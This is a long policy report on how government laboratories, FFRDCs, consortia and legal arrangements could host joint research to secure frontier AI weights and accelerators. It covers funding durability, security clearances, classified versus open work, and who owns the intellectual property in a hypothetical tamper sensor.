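The laboratories already have buildings and staff, so they should be able to start research quickly once the parties reach an agreement. The delay usually comes during the negotiation. Federal law gives an agency 30 days to approve, reject or request changes to a CRADA that a contractor-run laboratory proposes, but this limit covers only the final review. The talks between the laboratory and the company have no deadline, and a request for changes can begin another round.

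The Energy Department has standard terms for these agreements, and a company that accepts them can expect a quicker decision. An AI developer or chip designer working on SL5 would probably want exceptions, for example on liability for stolen secrets or on who may see an unreleased chip design. If the work were classified, the company's engineers would need clearances. The first agreement is likely to be slow for these reasons, but later ones could reuse its terms.

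The laboratories' recent AI projects give some idea of the total time. OpenAI's model was running on the classified network at Los Alamos seven months after the two announced their agreement. The NNSA and Anthropic took about 16 months to go from their first classified tests to announcing the nuclear-risk classifier. Both were software projects. The lithography CRADA is closer to research on tamper-resistant accelerators, and its prototype took three and a half years.

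Government supervision adds to the delay. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Energy Department tightened oversight of its FFRDCs after concerns about how it managed them, which led to complaints about micromanagement and lost flexibility. Cook and Pruet (2025) also argue in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* that the nuclear weapons laboratories need immediate changes to become agile enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. Both work at Los Alamos, so they have an interest in giving the laboratories more freedom, but they also know the obstacles firsthand.

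Under a master agreement, the company and the laboratory could settle terms on liability, secrecy and publication once, then add each experiment as a short work order. This would suit a chip designer that wanted a laboratory to attack successive prototypes.

### How programs end

Congress votes on most research budgets every year, so a long contract does not guarantee its funding. MITRE's contract had a maximum of $5 billion over 25 years when NIST announced it in 2014, but the first three orders came to about $29 million, or 0.6 percent of that. The laboratories have a similar problem with temporary funds. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes $150 million that Congress gave the Energy Department to build AI models with industry. The money is available only through 2026, so an SL5 project that began in 2027 could not count on it.

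Good performance does not guarantee continued funding either. GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (July 1992) found SEMATECH on schedule to meet its main goal, yet the Pentagon was planning to phase out its direct funding against the members' wishes. Congress kept funding SEMATECH, probably partly because it had powerful supporters in the 14 large companies that had put their own money into it. In another 1992 report, GAO credited much of SEMATECH's success to the members' leadership and the close involvement of their senior executives. A government laboratory's SL5 program might do equally good research but have nobody outside the government to defend its budget.

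Replacing public money with private money takes a long time. According to IFP, the public share of IMEC's funding was 90 percent in 1984, 50 percent in 1992 and 20 percent by 2004. The CHIPS Act provided five years of funding, three fewer than IMEC needed to get the public share down to half. The Manufacturing USA institutes, a network of public-private research centers, also had five years of federal funding. As it ran down, according to the National Academies, only large companies could afford to keep the institutes going, and they could not justify paying for projects that mainly helped smaller firms. An SL5 body would risk losing its most important work in the same way, because the most expensive protections mainly benefit the public.

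Members can leave too. IFP writes that SEMATECH "infamously failed" when companies stopped paying after it ended a two-year period in which only members could license its results. Howell and Wessner blame the loss of public funding instead. Both explanations are plausible, because SEMATECH depended more on its members once the subsidy had gone, but "failed" is too strong for a consortium that continued for many years without federal support. By contrast, anyone may keep using the Caliptra design if a founder leaves, but somebody has to pay the engineers who fix flaws like the one disclosed in August 2026.

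Contract terms offer only limited protection from a new administration. Commerce canceled both Natcast's agreement, which was written to survive a change of president, and SMART USA's, which was not. Natcast was especially vulnerable because it was so new. The Office of Legal Counsel wrote that it would ordinarily worry about private parties who had relied on its earlier advice, but it gave that concern little weight because Natcast had drawn only $50 million and its leaders had helped create the arrangement. A body that had already signed up laboratories, staff and paying members might have had a stronger reliance claim.

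NIST's FFRDC has lasted much better. MITRE (2024) announced that the center's contract had been renewed through 2029, and the center has stayed open through three changes of president. The five-year reviews gave each administration a chance to change the work without closing the center. Its small size may also have helped, since canceling it would have freed far less money than canceling Natcast.

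### Four legal routes for a new body

The Justice Department found that Commerce violated the Government Corporation Control Act when it created Natcast. The Act still allows at least four ways to set up an SL5 research program, which differ in how soon work could begin and what could stop it.

Work inside an agency can start soonest because it needs no new organization, and it avoids the 1945 act completely. Hiring is the main difficulty. The Federation of American Scientists reports that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the salary cap for most federal employees, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. Agencies are also not always quick. GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) dates the new NSTC charter to April 2026, about eight months after Commerce canceled Natcast's agreement. Working inside an agency protects a program from arguments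 about its legal status, but a new secretary can change its priorities at any time. This arrangement works best for measurement and testing that the agency would do anyway.

A contract or grant to an existing organization is nearly as quick if the organization already has the right people. Commerce took about eight months to choose SMART USA's operator through open competition. An agency does not "establish" a corporation by hiring one that others founded for their own reasons. For example, the Office of Legal Counsel approved a NASA partnership with a company that wanted high-definition television images for its own commercial use. Informal encouragement from an agency is usually acceptable, but supplying the founders, the bylaws and all the money is not.

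AI companies could use this route by founding a consortium with their own lawyers and initial funds before asking for federal support. SEMATECH's members did much the same when they formed it four months before Congress authorized the Defense Department's grants, and they paid half the cost. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 Task Force, is another possible partner, since no agency created it for this purpose. An existing organization can also survive the loss of a federal award if it has other income, although the Semiconductor Research Corporation still had to lay off most of its staff after SMART USA closed.

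Sponsoring a new FFRDC takes about 17 or 18 months, while adding a task to an existing center can be much faster. The sponsor avoids the problem with the 1945 act by choosing an established university, company or nonprofit as operator. Arranging for a new corporation to run the center could repeat Commerce's mistake. The program gets a five-year agreement, a formal review before each renewal, and a rule that the sponsor should provide reasonable continuity, but its annual budget is not guaranteed. The federation suggests starting with a few dozen researchers and a few tens of millions of dollars a year, which would limit the loss if a sponsor later changed its mind.

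A statute that names the new body gives the most protection, but its timing is the hardest to plan. Congress has to authorize the corporation specifically. The Office of Legal Counsel cites laws that told officials to establish nonprofit foundations for medical and agricultural research, and one that gave official duties to an existing private corporation that regulates horse racing. After the law passes, the body still has to be set up. In August 2022, the CHIPS and Science Act required the Energy Department to create a foundation for energy research, and the department named the foundation's first board 21 months later, in May 2024.

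If Congress chartered the body by statute, a hostile secretary could not void it for lack of authorization, and only Congress could repeal the charter. Congress could still cut its budget, and officials could delay its projects if the statute required their approval. A law that provided several years of money at once and limited those approvals would be considerably stronger. Because nobody can predict when Congress will act, it makes sense to begin SL5 research through an existing center or laboratory while seeking the statute. The early projects would give Congress some evidence about what a permanent body should do.

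## How each arrangement handles secrets

A joint research body can fail because its members cannot tell each other what they know, even if it starts quickly and survives several elections. Different rules protect chip designers' plans, AI developers' code and intelligence agencies' methods of attack. Some of the engineers who need the results are also foreign citizens to whom the government will not give security clearances.

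### Classified knowledge and open inspection

Nevo says, as do Gekker and colleagues, that defense against the most capable states depends partly on classified knowledge. A company that studies only published attacks will prepare for the wrong ones. Nevo therefore wants regular and emergency intelligence reports on threats to AI systems, and faster security clearances so that key people in industry can read them.

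The opposing view is that nobody should trust security they cannot examine. Outside engineers cannot find the mistakes in a secret design, and customers cannot rule out a back door. A chipmaker that sells worldwide has good reason to refuse a circuit it cannot explain to foreign buyers, so a secret defense may go unused even if it works well.

Secret knowledge strengthened one public encryption standard and appears to have weakened another. In the 1970s IBM designed DES, a federal encryption standard, with advice from the NSA, and kept the reasons for some of its choices secret. Many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. In 1990 two academics published a powerful method of attack, and DES turned out to resist it unusually well. IBM's designers had known about the method since 1974 and had kept quiet after talking to the NSA. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator that the NSA had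 promoted and that contained unexplained constants. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had built in a back door.

AES, the successor to DES, came from an open competition. Two Belgians designed it, researchers around the world tried to break it, and in 2003 the US government approved it for Top Secret information. An open design can evidently protect the most sensitive secrets as long as the keys stay private. Hardware is harder to design openly, since a tamper sensor may depend partly on the attacker not knowing where it is or what triggers it.

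The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted wanted both the sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports and an open library of tools and guidance. They ranked the sharing second in importance among AI security priorities and the library first in cost-effectiveness.

### Clearances for people

A personnel clearance is the government's decision that someone may see classified information up to a certain level, usually Secret or Top Secret. Investigators check the person's history, and an adjudicator then decides whether to grant the clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of these investigations. Even a cleared person may see only the classified information their job requires.

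Company employees applying for a first Top Secret clearance wait an average of 243 days, according to ClearanceJobs: 20 days to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. The government-wide figures in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) look much better, partly because they measure different things. The council, which oversees vetting across agencies, groups Top Secret cases under "high risk" and Secret cases under "moderate risk".

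| What the figure covers | Top Secret or high risk | Secret or moderate risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company applicants, whole process, all cases | 243 days | 197 days | ClearanceJobs |
| All applicants, whole process, fastest 90 percent, January to March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days | Performance Accountability Council |
| Investigation only, all cases, April to June 2026 | 82 days | 57 days | Performance Accountability Council |
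| Preliminary decision to let someone start work, April to June 2026 | 24 days | 11 days | Performance Accountability Council |

These figures are less precise than they look. *DCSA Processing Times*, an article on the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net, reports that GAO sampled 42 official timing statistics and found 36 of them inaccurate. Individual cases also vary widely. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) warns that complicated histories and waits for polygraph tests can make a Top Secret case take a year or longer.

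It is unclear whether the clearance process will keep getting faster. GAO found that average times for a first Top Secret clearance grew between fiscal 2022 and 2025. Those times fell sharply in early 2026, but the number of pending investigations then rose from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000 by the June quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

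Waits this long would be a particular problem for a consortium that borrows its engineers. SEMATECH's shortest assignments lasted six months, and an engineer borrowed for that long would probably go home before a Top Secret clearance arrived. About 80 percent of people in government vetting start work based on a preliminary decision, so a borrowed engineer might begin on the unclassified part of a project. Existing centers and laboratories have a large advantage because much of their staff is already cleared. Within the Department of War, accepting someone whom another office has already vetted takes a day or two.

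### Clearances for companies

Before a company's employees can do classified work, the company itself needs a facility clearance. Under a federal rule quoted in Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a company cannot request one for itself, so an AI developer would first need an agency or a cleared contractor that wanted the developer for a classified project. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency handles about 1,500 to 1,700 facility clearance applications a year and was returning 67 percent of them as incomplete in December 2025. It does not publish a processing time.

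*How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance* lists further steps after the application is approved, including clearances for the company's senior managers, an internal DCSA assessment, resolution of any foreign ownership problem, and an orientation meeting. A large cloud company that already runs classified systems has completed these steps, but a younger AI developer may not have.

Foreign ownership could cause the most trouble. Every applicant must disclose its foreign ties in a standard certificate. According to DCSA's *Mitigation Process*, a company is ineligible if foreign interests might dominate its management in a way that would harm classified work. A company with a foreign shareholder can still qualify, since the shareholder can agree to limits on its influence. But an AI developer that raises billions of dollars from investors around the world might have to revisit the question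 after each funding round. Companies have 30 days to report a significant change. In March 2026 an industry representative asked for more time, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026). She also asked DCSA to stop forcing universities through a process designed for businesses, which matters for any university-run center.

### Foreign citizens

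Only US citizens can hold a full personnel clearance. In rare cases a non-citizen with unusual skills can get a limited authorization, but it does not extend to Top Secret. Export controls are another barrier, because showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export unless that person is a permanent resident. Published research is generally exempt, which is a practical reason to keep work open where possible.

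These rules could exclude a large part of the AI workforce, though the evidence on how large is poor. Thiergart described an "extremely high proportion" of non-citizens among AI companies' technical staff, some of them perhaps irreplaceable. Her only figure, an informal guess based partly on rumor, was that about 70 percent of xAI's technical staff might be East Asian. That figure concerns origin rather than citizenship. A naturalized engineer born in China can apply for a clearance, but a Canadian on a work visa cannot. Before designing a cleared program, a sponsor should ask the companies how many of the relevant engineers are citizens.

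Thiergart prefers new vetting systems that accept anyone who wants to work for the American side and can pass. The private vetting in the SL5 draft could in principle do this, because it controls access to a company's own secrets. For the two most sensitive levels, it includes interviews with the applicant and references, and the highest level also requires repeat screening every 13 months. But Thiergart and colleagues have not decided what would count as an equivalent check on someone whose records are abroad. Nevo suggests changing employment law to permit stricter screening, and cites as a precedent the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power.

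### How much of the research is classified?

The SL5 draft ends its main argument and its appendix with lists of open questions, 17 in all. About six of them depend on knowledge or powers that mainly the government has:

- whether private vetting is good enough
- whether long-distance links between sites can withstand a hostile state
- whether commercial encryption devices can replace the NSA's
- which category of emission protection a secure room needs
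- how much shielding a rack needs
- whether a company can meaningfully certify its own building

Most of the other 11 are engineering problems, such as how to keep a network running when an encryption device fails and cuts the link. This count is crude, because one classified question could matter more than ten ordinary ones, but it suggests that a body could do much of the work without clearances and that clearing the whole staff would be a costly mistake.

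### Work that can be open

A root of trust is well suited to open research because its security should depend on the keys inside each chip, not on hiding the circuit. Many chipmakers have to build the same design, and their customers need a reason to believe the identity each chip reports. When the Caliptra project disclosed flaws in the design in 2026, every company using it could check its own chips.

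Formal verification can also be open. It means proving mathematically that a program or circuit always has a stated property, for example that it never gives the host processor access to decrypted weights. A computer can check the finished proof, so users don't have to trust whoever wrote it. Nevo wants DARPA to develop tools that organizations could use without expert staff. The tools can be public even when a company applies them to secret code. However, a proof covers only the stated property, so a chip with fully verified software may still leak secrets through radio emissions.

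Open research also lets American engineers use foreign ideas. For example, Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a research design from a public paper, for controlling the order of a chip's operations. Ascend is the name of Huawei's accelerators.

### Commercial secrets

Developers have good reason to hide their cluster designs and internal code, which can show rivals how they train models efficiently. Security researchers often need such information. For instance, the cap on data leaving a weight enclave depends on the model's size, which many developers keep secret. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Anyone testing that idea has to know how the developer uses those answers.

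Government clearances do little to protect commercial secrets, because an engineer with a Top Secret clearance may still work for a competitor. Projects that involve these secrets need confidentiality agreements, separate workspaces and testers who don't work for a rival. Researchers could get some publishable results by testing an imaginary cluster with realistic traffic, but the developer would still have to repeat the test privately on its own system.

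### Classified methods

Anti-tamper research, emission control and attack testing often involve classified methods. Some of the techniques the government would use to protect an accelerator also protect weapons that an enemy might capture, so publishing how they work could help someone defeat them. Attack testers who use software flaws unknown to the manufacturer can no longer use them once the manufacturer fixes them.

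Emission control, also known as TEMPEST, protects against the signals that escape from electronic equipment. According to an older paper from SANS, a security training organization, the detailed US requirements are classified, and only the government and approved contractors can buy the most secure class of equipment. The Foundation for American Innovation found that current data center standards rarely recommend adequate emission controls outside classified settings, so commercial engineers also get little practice with them.

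The SL5 draft shows how awkward this is for a private project. It relies on a 1992 government memorandum for emission tests and an NSA specification for shielded enclosures, and it links to copies of both on unofficial websites. A company could meet these requirements and still not know whether they would stop a modern attacker. A government laboratory might find out by measuring one loaded AI rack, then publish only the shielding it recommends.

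Secrecy is not always necessary forever. Nevo wants agencies to license or release some anti-tamper technology to chipmakers.

### A cleared annex to an open project

Most useful projects will mix public, commercially secret and classified work. For example, the connection between a tamper sensor and the rest of a chip could be public, the chip's layout commercially secret, and the best way to attack it classified. A body can handle this by keeping most of its work open and giving the sensitive parts to a smaller, separate group.

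The open Caliptra project, for example, could add a standard connection that lets any sensor signal the chip to erase its keys. Each chipmaker would choose its own sensors and keep their positions secret. A cleared team at a laboratory such as Sandia would then attack the finished chip and tell the designer only which requirement the chip had failed, much as the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs.

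Getting lessons out of the annex is difficult. A repair can reveal the attack that prompted it, and after the NSA's random-number generator, engineers would be right to question a change that nobody can explain. The open project could require every change to have a public reason that reviewers accept on its merits. Chipmakers would then have to make any repair that failed this test privately, in their own products.

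An FFRDC may be the easiest place to combine public, company-confidential and classified work, since one of them, the Software Engineering Institute, already does both public and restricted work and has no products to sell. An FFRDC could keep a public laboratory, private test benches for individual companies, and a classified annex on another site. The Energy Department's laboratories are strongest on classified work, and already have open user facilities and classified computing. Their main difficulty would be admitting foreign engineers from AI companies beyond the open areas.

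An industry consortium could do the open and commercial work itself and contract with a laboratory for classified tests, much as SEMATECH contracted with Sandia for help with equipment. Only the few employees of member companies who read the full results would need clearances. The Commerce Department's semiconductor center could fund public measurement research at NIST and confidential projects at companies, but it would need the Defense Department's help with classified work.

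The NSA uses a simple version of this system. It publishes security guidance for anyone to read and keeps other documents, including a restricted version of its advice on one web attack, behind a login that requires a Department of War identity card.

### The UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research

Britain has tried to combine an intelligence agency with open academic research in the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government announced at a NATO conference on November 25, 2024. LASR (2024) lists its partners as the government, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, a company that runs innovation programs. The government partners include the Foreign Office, the technology department and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to UKAuthority's *Government sets up Laboratory for AI Security Research*.

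LASR started with £8.22 million (roughly $10 million) from a government security fund. This money was meant to attract much more from industry. The starting budget is about a tenth of SEMATECH's yearly federal funding. It can pay for researchers and small projects, but not for a factory or a large hardware laboratory.

Universities do much of the research. The University of Oxford announced plans for a first group of ten doctoral students in five departments and for studies of AI supply chains and national preparedness. Plexal brings in companies, and its *LASR work commences* describes a dedicated space for AI security. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* lists turning research into commercial products among LASR's aims. LASR also invites proposals on particular problems. A call on AI infrastructure security has closed, and LASR ran another on supply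 chains from March to July 2026.

This arrangement could let GCHQ direct students toward important problems without telling them which attacks it has seen. So far, LASR offers little public evidence that bringing an intelligence agency and universities together produces better defenses, or that industry has matched the government's money. In 2026 its website had a section for its latest findings with none listed, and placeholder Latin text where doctoral projects should have been. Its researchers may well publish through their universities, some work for the government could be secret, and two years is early for doctoral research.

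The more useful lesson for SL5 is that a country can start an open program with intelligence agencies as partners for about $10 million, if it doesn't expect the program to break into accelerators.

### Would a shared center be too tempting a target?

A center that worked with every leading AI company might hold details of their chip plans, cluster designs and unfixed weaknesses, along with the government's methods of attack. A hostile state could then steal from one place what it would otherwise have to collect from many. Nevo's list of ways to attack AI systems includes targeting extra, less secure copies of sensitive data and outside suppliers with access to information, and a careless center would create both risks.

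A 2015 breach at the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran federal background investigations, compromised more than 21 million records, according to Legis1's *Pentagon's $4.6 Billion Background Check System Still Broken, Congress Told*. A shared vetting system for AI staff would create a similar target, a list of everyone who can access the model weights and what might make each of them vulnerable to pressure.

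A joint center would add a target for theft without removing any, because the companies would keep their own copies of the secrets they share with it. Supporters usually reply, correctly, that the targets already exist. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an unprecedented concentration of value in AI training data centers, and none of them meets SL5. A well-guarded joint center might also be harder to rob than the companies.

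A joint center doesn't need to collect most of its members' secrets. It can test network limits with random numbers instead of real model weights. Its staff can examine code at the developer's own site, give each company a separate workspace, and destroy test data when a project ends. The chip designer can keep the only full report on an unfixed flaw. Vetting records can stay with each employer or with the agency that made the decision. These precautions would make the research somewhat less efficient, since researchers would find it harder to notice that two companies had the same weakness.

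The objection is therefore strong against a central archive and much weaker against a shared test laboratory. Laboratory staff would still remember what they had seen, and a foreign intelligence service would try to recruit them. A center should limit how many companies' secrets any one employee learns.

Shared designs carry a related risk even if nobody stores anything centrally. If every accelerator used the same root of trust, one flaw could expose all of them. Thiergart and colleagues address this problem on links between SL5 sites by requiring two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that an attacker has to defeat both. Doing the same inside every accelerator would be expensive, but a data center could at least have a second, unrelated device check each accelerator's firmware before releasing the weights.

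## Who owns the results

If a joint program develops an excellent tamper sensor and only one company has the right to use it, most AI accelerators could remain unprotected. But if every company can use the sensor for free, the firm with the best ideas may keep them out of the program. People who design research partnerships disagree about which risk is worse.

The case for exclusive rights is that companies contribute secrets as well as money and want an advantage in return. In a review of its first decade, SEMATECH acknowledged that non-members had benefited considerably because they could buy the improved equipment on the same terms as members. It added that, with the industry out of danger, its board would expect more competitive advantage for those who paid.

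The case for open access is that a hostile state can steal from whichever AI developer has the weakest defenses, so a protection that only one company may use does much less for national security. Public funding strengthens this argument. GAO's *Federal Research* (1989) agreed with the Congressional Budget Office that the government can reasonably help particular companies if the public benefits go beyond those companies. It counted the spread of SEMATECH's results through the rest of the industry among these benefits.

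### Free riders

In a panel discussion published in the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003), Kenneth Flamm explained how joint research depends on spillover, the extent to which one company's research helps its rivals. He measured it on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 describes a joint venture whose members share everything. When spillovers are very high, companies that plan their research together do more of it than they would separately, because each considers the benefit to the others. When spillovers are very low, they do less, and for levels in between the theory makes no clear prediction.

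Ownership rules affect how much companies benefit from research they did not pay for. Suppose a tamper sensor costs $20 million to develop and is worth $8 million to each of four chipmakers. None of them would develop it alone. If all four split the cost equally, each pays $5 million and has a net gain of $3 million.

If outsiders can use the sensor for free, a chipmaker that leaves pays nothing and still gets the $8 million benefit. If one leaves, the other three pay about $6.7 million each, which is still worthwhile. If a second leaves, the remaining two would each have to pay $10 million for something worth $8 million to them, and the project collapses. A rule that only members may use the sensor would prevent this, since a company that left would lose its $3 million gain.

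The government could also prevent the collapse by paying half the cost. Two chipmakers would then pay $5 million each and still gain, even with the other two using the sensor for free. A subsidy can therefore partly replace exclusive rights, but it does not help if a company joined mainly to have something its rivals lack.

### The default rules

Research agreements usually distinguish background IP, the rights that partners bring into a project, from foreground IP, the rights in what the project produces. Federal rules mostly concern foreground IP. But a free license to a new sensor is of little use if the sensor only works with a part that one partner patented years earlier. The *IP Policy* of iNEMI, an electronics manufacturing consortium, addresses this problem by having participants declare the background patents they are willing to share, which everyone else in the project can then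 use under a royalty-free license.

Patent rights start with the inventors, who have usually agreed to transfer them to their employers. If the inventors work for different organizations, those organizations own the patent jointly. Under US law, each joint owner may use the invention, or let others use it, without asking or paying the other owners, unless they have agreed otherwise. A company that wants exclusive rights therefore needs an agreement with its partners even if the government contributes nothing.

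The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 sets the usual rules for inventions made with federal money. It lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses own what they invent under a federal contract, grant or cooperative agreement. Presidential policy since 1983 has extended similar treatment to large companies where other laws allow it. The Energy Department is a partial exception, because the government owns what a large company invents under the department's contracts unless it waives that right.

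The act covers an invention if someone either thought of it or first made it work during the funded project. A company that had the idea years earlier but built the first working version with federal money still owes the government a license. *Information Paper*, a 2016 Army document on the law, explains that an owner has a year after claiming title to file a patent application, and should state in the application that the government has an interest.

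The government's license is free and permanent, but it covers only use by the government or on its behalf. A federal agency could hire a rival chipmaker to build the sensor into accelerators for a national laboratory. The rival could not then sell the same accelerators to a cloud company.

The government also has a "march-in" right, which allows the funding agency to make the patent's owner license someone else on reasonable terms. It applies in four situations:

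- the owner is not taking effective steps to put the invention to practical use
- the owner is not reasonably meeting health or safety needs
- the owner is not meeting requirements for public use in federal regulations
- the owner or its exclusive licensee has broken a commitment to manufacture in the United States

March-in would be a weak way to spread a security technology. A chipmaker that put the sensor in its own accelerators and refused to license it to competitors would be making practical use of it. The agency might argue that national safety required wider access, but nobody has tested that argument. No agency used march-in during the act's first four decades, although the Commerce Department threatened Harvard with it in August 2025. March-in also does not cover background patents, so a competitor might get a license and still be unable to build the product.

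A CRADA gives companies a better chance of exclusive rights. The company normally keeps what its own employees invent. The laboratory must offer the company the option of an exclusive license to inventions by laboratory staff, in a field of use that they agree on beforehand, such as AI accelerators. In both cases, the government keeps a license for its own use.

The CRADA law also protects unpatented information. The laboratory can withhold results for up to five years if they would have been trade secrets had the company produced them itself. Protection for secrets the company brought to the project has no such time limit. For an SL5 project, five years may be too short, because a report on how to break into an accelerator could help an attacker for as long as the chips are in service. The partners might need to classify such a report.

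Other transactions leave the most room for negotiation. Bayh-Dole does not automatically apply to them, so an agency could let a company keep all rights to the results, or ask for a license that covers the whole industry. This flexibility helps projects with unusual partners, but the parties have to negotiate terms that a standard agreement would supply.

### A tamper sensor with three inventors

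Suppose a chipmaker already has a patent on a mesh of fine wires inside a chip's package. Drilling into the package changes the electrical signals in the mesh, but so does heat, and a chip that erased its keys whenever it got hot would be useless. An AI developer works out how the temperature varies during training, and a public researcher then finds a way to distinguish heat from drilling. Together they invent a reliable sensor, each contributing enough to count as an inventor. The mesh is background IP and the new sensor is foreground IP.

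At SEMATECH, the two companies would be members and the researcher might work at a university that the consortium paid. Dunn (1997), in *Sematech's burgeoning patents may be future revenue generator*, reports the ownership rules as SEMATECH's general counsel, Bob Falstad, described them. Ownership generally followed inventorship, so the two companies and the university would own the sensor jointly. Every SEMATECH member would get a royalty-free license. The owners could also license outsiders, but could not agree to shut out another member.

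SEMATECH had about 70 patents of its own by then. It could license them to non-members if its board approved, but Falstad said this had not yet happened. The consortium used its patents defensively, to make sure nobody could stop it from using technology it had developed or sponsored.

The Pentagon provided half of SEMATECH's budget but received only limited rights to the results. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding*, signed in May 1988, let the department use SEMATECH's intellectual property in the same way as a member. The department could also pass the property to defense contractors for military work, but not for commercial use. These rights covered only what SEMATECH owned and developed, so the memorandum would not clearly cover a sensor owned by two members and a university. The U.S. Code also barred Defense Department staff from disclosing members' trade secrets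 and technical data except as the memorandum allowed, which should have made companies more willing to share them.

At an FFRDC, the sponsor would pay the researcher and the companies would probably pay their own engineers. The nonprofit that runs the center could claim the researcher's share of the patent under Bayh-Dole, and the government would get its license. The companies would own the other shares. The center has no products, so it would have little reason to withhold the sensor from anyone, and as a joint owner it could license every chipmaker that asked. The chipmaker would probably anticipate this and ask for a limit on licensing before it shared anything about its mesh. The researcher would normally expect to publish after giving the partners time to file a patent application.

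With a CRADA, the researcher would work at a laboratory such as Sandia. The chipmaker could get an exclusive license to use the laboratory's share in accelerators, while the AI developer might get one for a different field, such as sealed server racks. The two companies would still have to agree not to license their own shares to each other's competitors. The Energy Department's standard terms also call for partners to manufacture the resulting products substantially in the United States or negotiate some other benefit to the U.S. economy. This could be a problem for a chipmaker that has its best accelerators made in Taiwan.

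Ownership is harder to predict under the Commerce Department's research announcement. Awards are made as other transaction agreements, and NIST's *CHIPS Research and Development Office Broad Agency Announcement* (2026) keeps the condition that Commerce may ask for shares, royalties or licenses in return for funding. *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025), by the law firm Covington, describes this condition as a departure from earlier CHIPS programs.

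The chipmaker would most likely be the applicant, with the developer and the researcher's university as subrecipients, and would own whatever the three had agreed it should. What Commerce took in return for the award would affect how widely the sensor was used. Royalties would make the sensor more expensive, and shares in the chipmaker would give Commerce a financial interest in that company's success over its rivals'. A license could help the sensor spread if it let Commerce authorize other chipmakers to use it commercially. The announcement permits Commerce to ask for a license but does not specify how broad it would be.

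Commerce must also include terms on domestic production and on keeping the funded intellectual property, including software, out of the control of foreign adversaries. These terms are sensible for a secret manufacturing process but could make it hard to release the sensor's design publicly. If the partners hoped to contribute the design to Caliptra, they would need to settle this before signing.

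Caliptra uses the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source license. Anyone may copy, change and sell the design without paying or publishing their changes, but they must keep the required notices. Contributors still own their work, but they give every user a free license to any of their patents that their contributions necessarily infringe, alone or as part of the design. Anyone who sues claiming that the design infringes a patent loses their own patent license for it. Under the contributor agreement, contributors confirm that they have the right to grant these permissions.

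The AI developer could therefore make the sensor's circuit design free for the whole industry, even if the chipmaker objected. As a joint owner of the patent, it can license others in the United States unless the partners have agreed otherwise. In some other countries, including Britain, it would need the other owners' consent. The chipmaker would still own its mesh patent. If it contributed nothing itself, the Apache license would not give Caliptra's users the right to use the mesh, whose wires produce the signals that the circuit interprets.

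This table compares the likely results if the partners accept each arrangement's usual terms.

| Arrangement | Owner of the new sensor | Who can use it commercially | Government's rights | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | Both companies and the university | All members free; outsiders with a license from an owner | Member-like use of SEMATECH's own property | Patent; other details shared with members |
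| FFRDC | Both companies and the center's operator | The owners and anyone they license | Free license for government use; march-in on the operator's share | Usually, after a patent filing |
| Laboratory CRADA | Both companies and the laboratory's operator | Possibly one company in each field | Free license for government use | Some results withheld for up to five years |
| Commerce announcement | Negotiable | Negotiable, with limits on foreign control | Possible license, royalties or shares | Negotiable |
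| Caliptra | The inventors' employers | Anyone, for the contributed design | Same as any user, plus any rights from funding | Design public from the start |

Patents may matter less for this sensor than the table suggests. Falstad told Dunn that SEMATECH decided whether to patent an invention partly by considering how easily it could detect someone else using it. Tamper sensors are meant to be hard to find, so the owners might never discover that a rival had copied theirs. A patent application also normally becomes public after 18 months, which helps attackers as well as competitors. The government can order an application kept secret if publication would harm national security, but the owner then has to wait for its patent. The chipmaker might reasonably patent the general method and keep the arrangement of the wires as a trade secret.

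### The extreme-ultraviolet lithography partnership

The best-known dispute over who benefited from laboratory research concerns extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. EUV machines print circuits with light of a 13.5-nanometer wavelength, which is much shorter than earlier machines used and allows finer patterns. Because air and glass absorb this light, the machines work in a vacuum and use extremely precise mirrors instead of lenses.

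Researchers in Japan and at Bell Labs did some of the early work on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in the 1980s, and the Energy Department's laboratories developed it further. When the department ended its funding in 1996, Intel kept the research going. In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola formed EUV LLC, which signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with the Livermore, Sandia and Berkeley laboratories. The chipmakers committed about $250 million over three years. Micron, Infineon and IBM joined later.

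EUV LLC got rights to the laboratories' lithography inventions in return for its funding and could license them to equipment makers. Its members wanted to buy EUV machines rather than build them, so they needed to find an equipment maker. The leading ones were Nikon and Canon of Japan and ASML of the Netherlands. The main American candidate, Silicon Valley Group (SVG), was much weaker. GCA, the lithography company that SEMATECH had tried to save, had already closed.

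US officials and members of Congress objected to giving Japanese competitors technology from American laboratories. ASML, a Dutch company, was more acceptable. It joined in 1999 after promising the Energy Department that it would do some of its research and manufacturing in the United States and buy American components. SVG, the last large American maker of lithography machines, also had access to the technology. The laboratories showed a working prototype in April 2001. The following month, ASML completed its purchase of SVG after a US national security review.

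ASML then spent billions of euros and well over a decade turning the technology into a product. It relied on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and a light source from Cymer, a San Diego company it bought in 2013. Chipmakers began using EUV for large-scale production around 2019. Nikon and Canon had given up on it, and ASML is still the only company that makes EUV machines.

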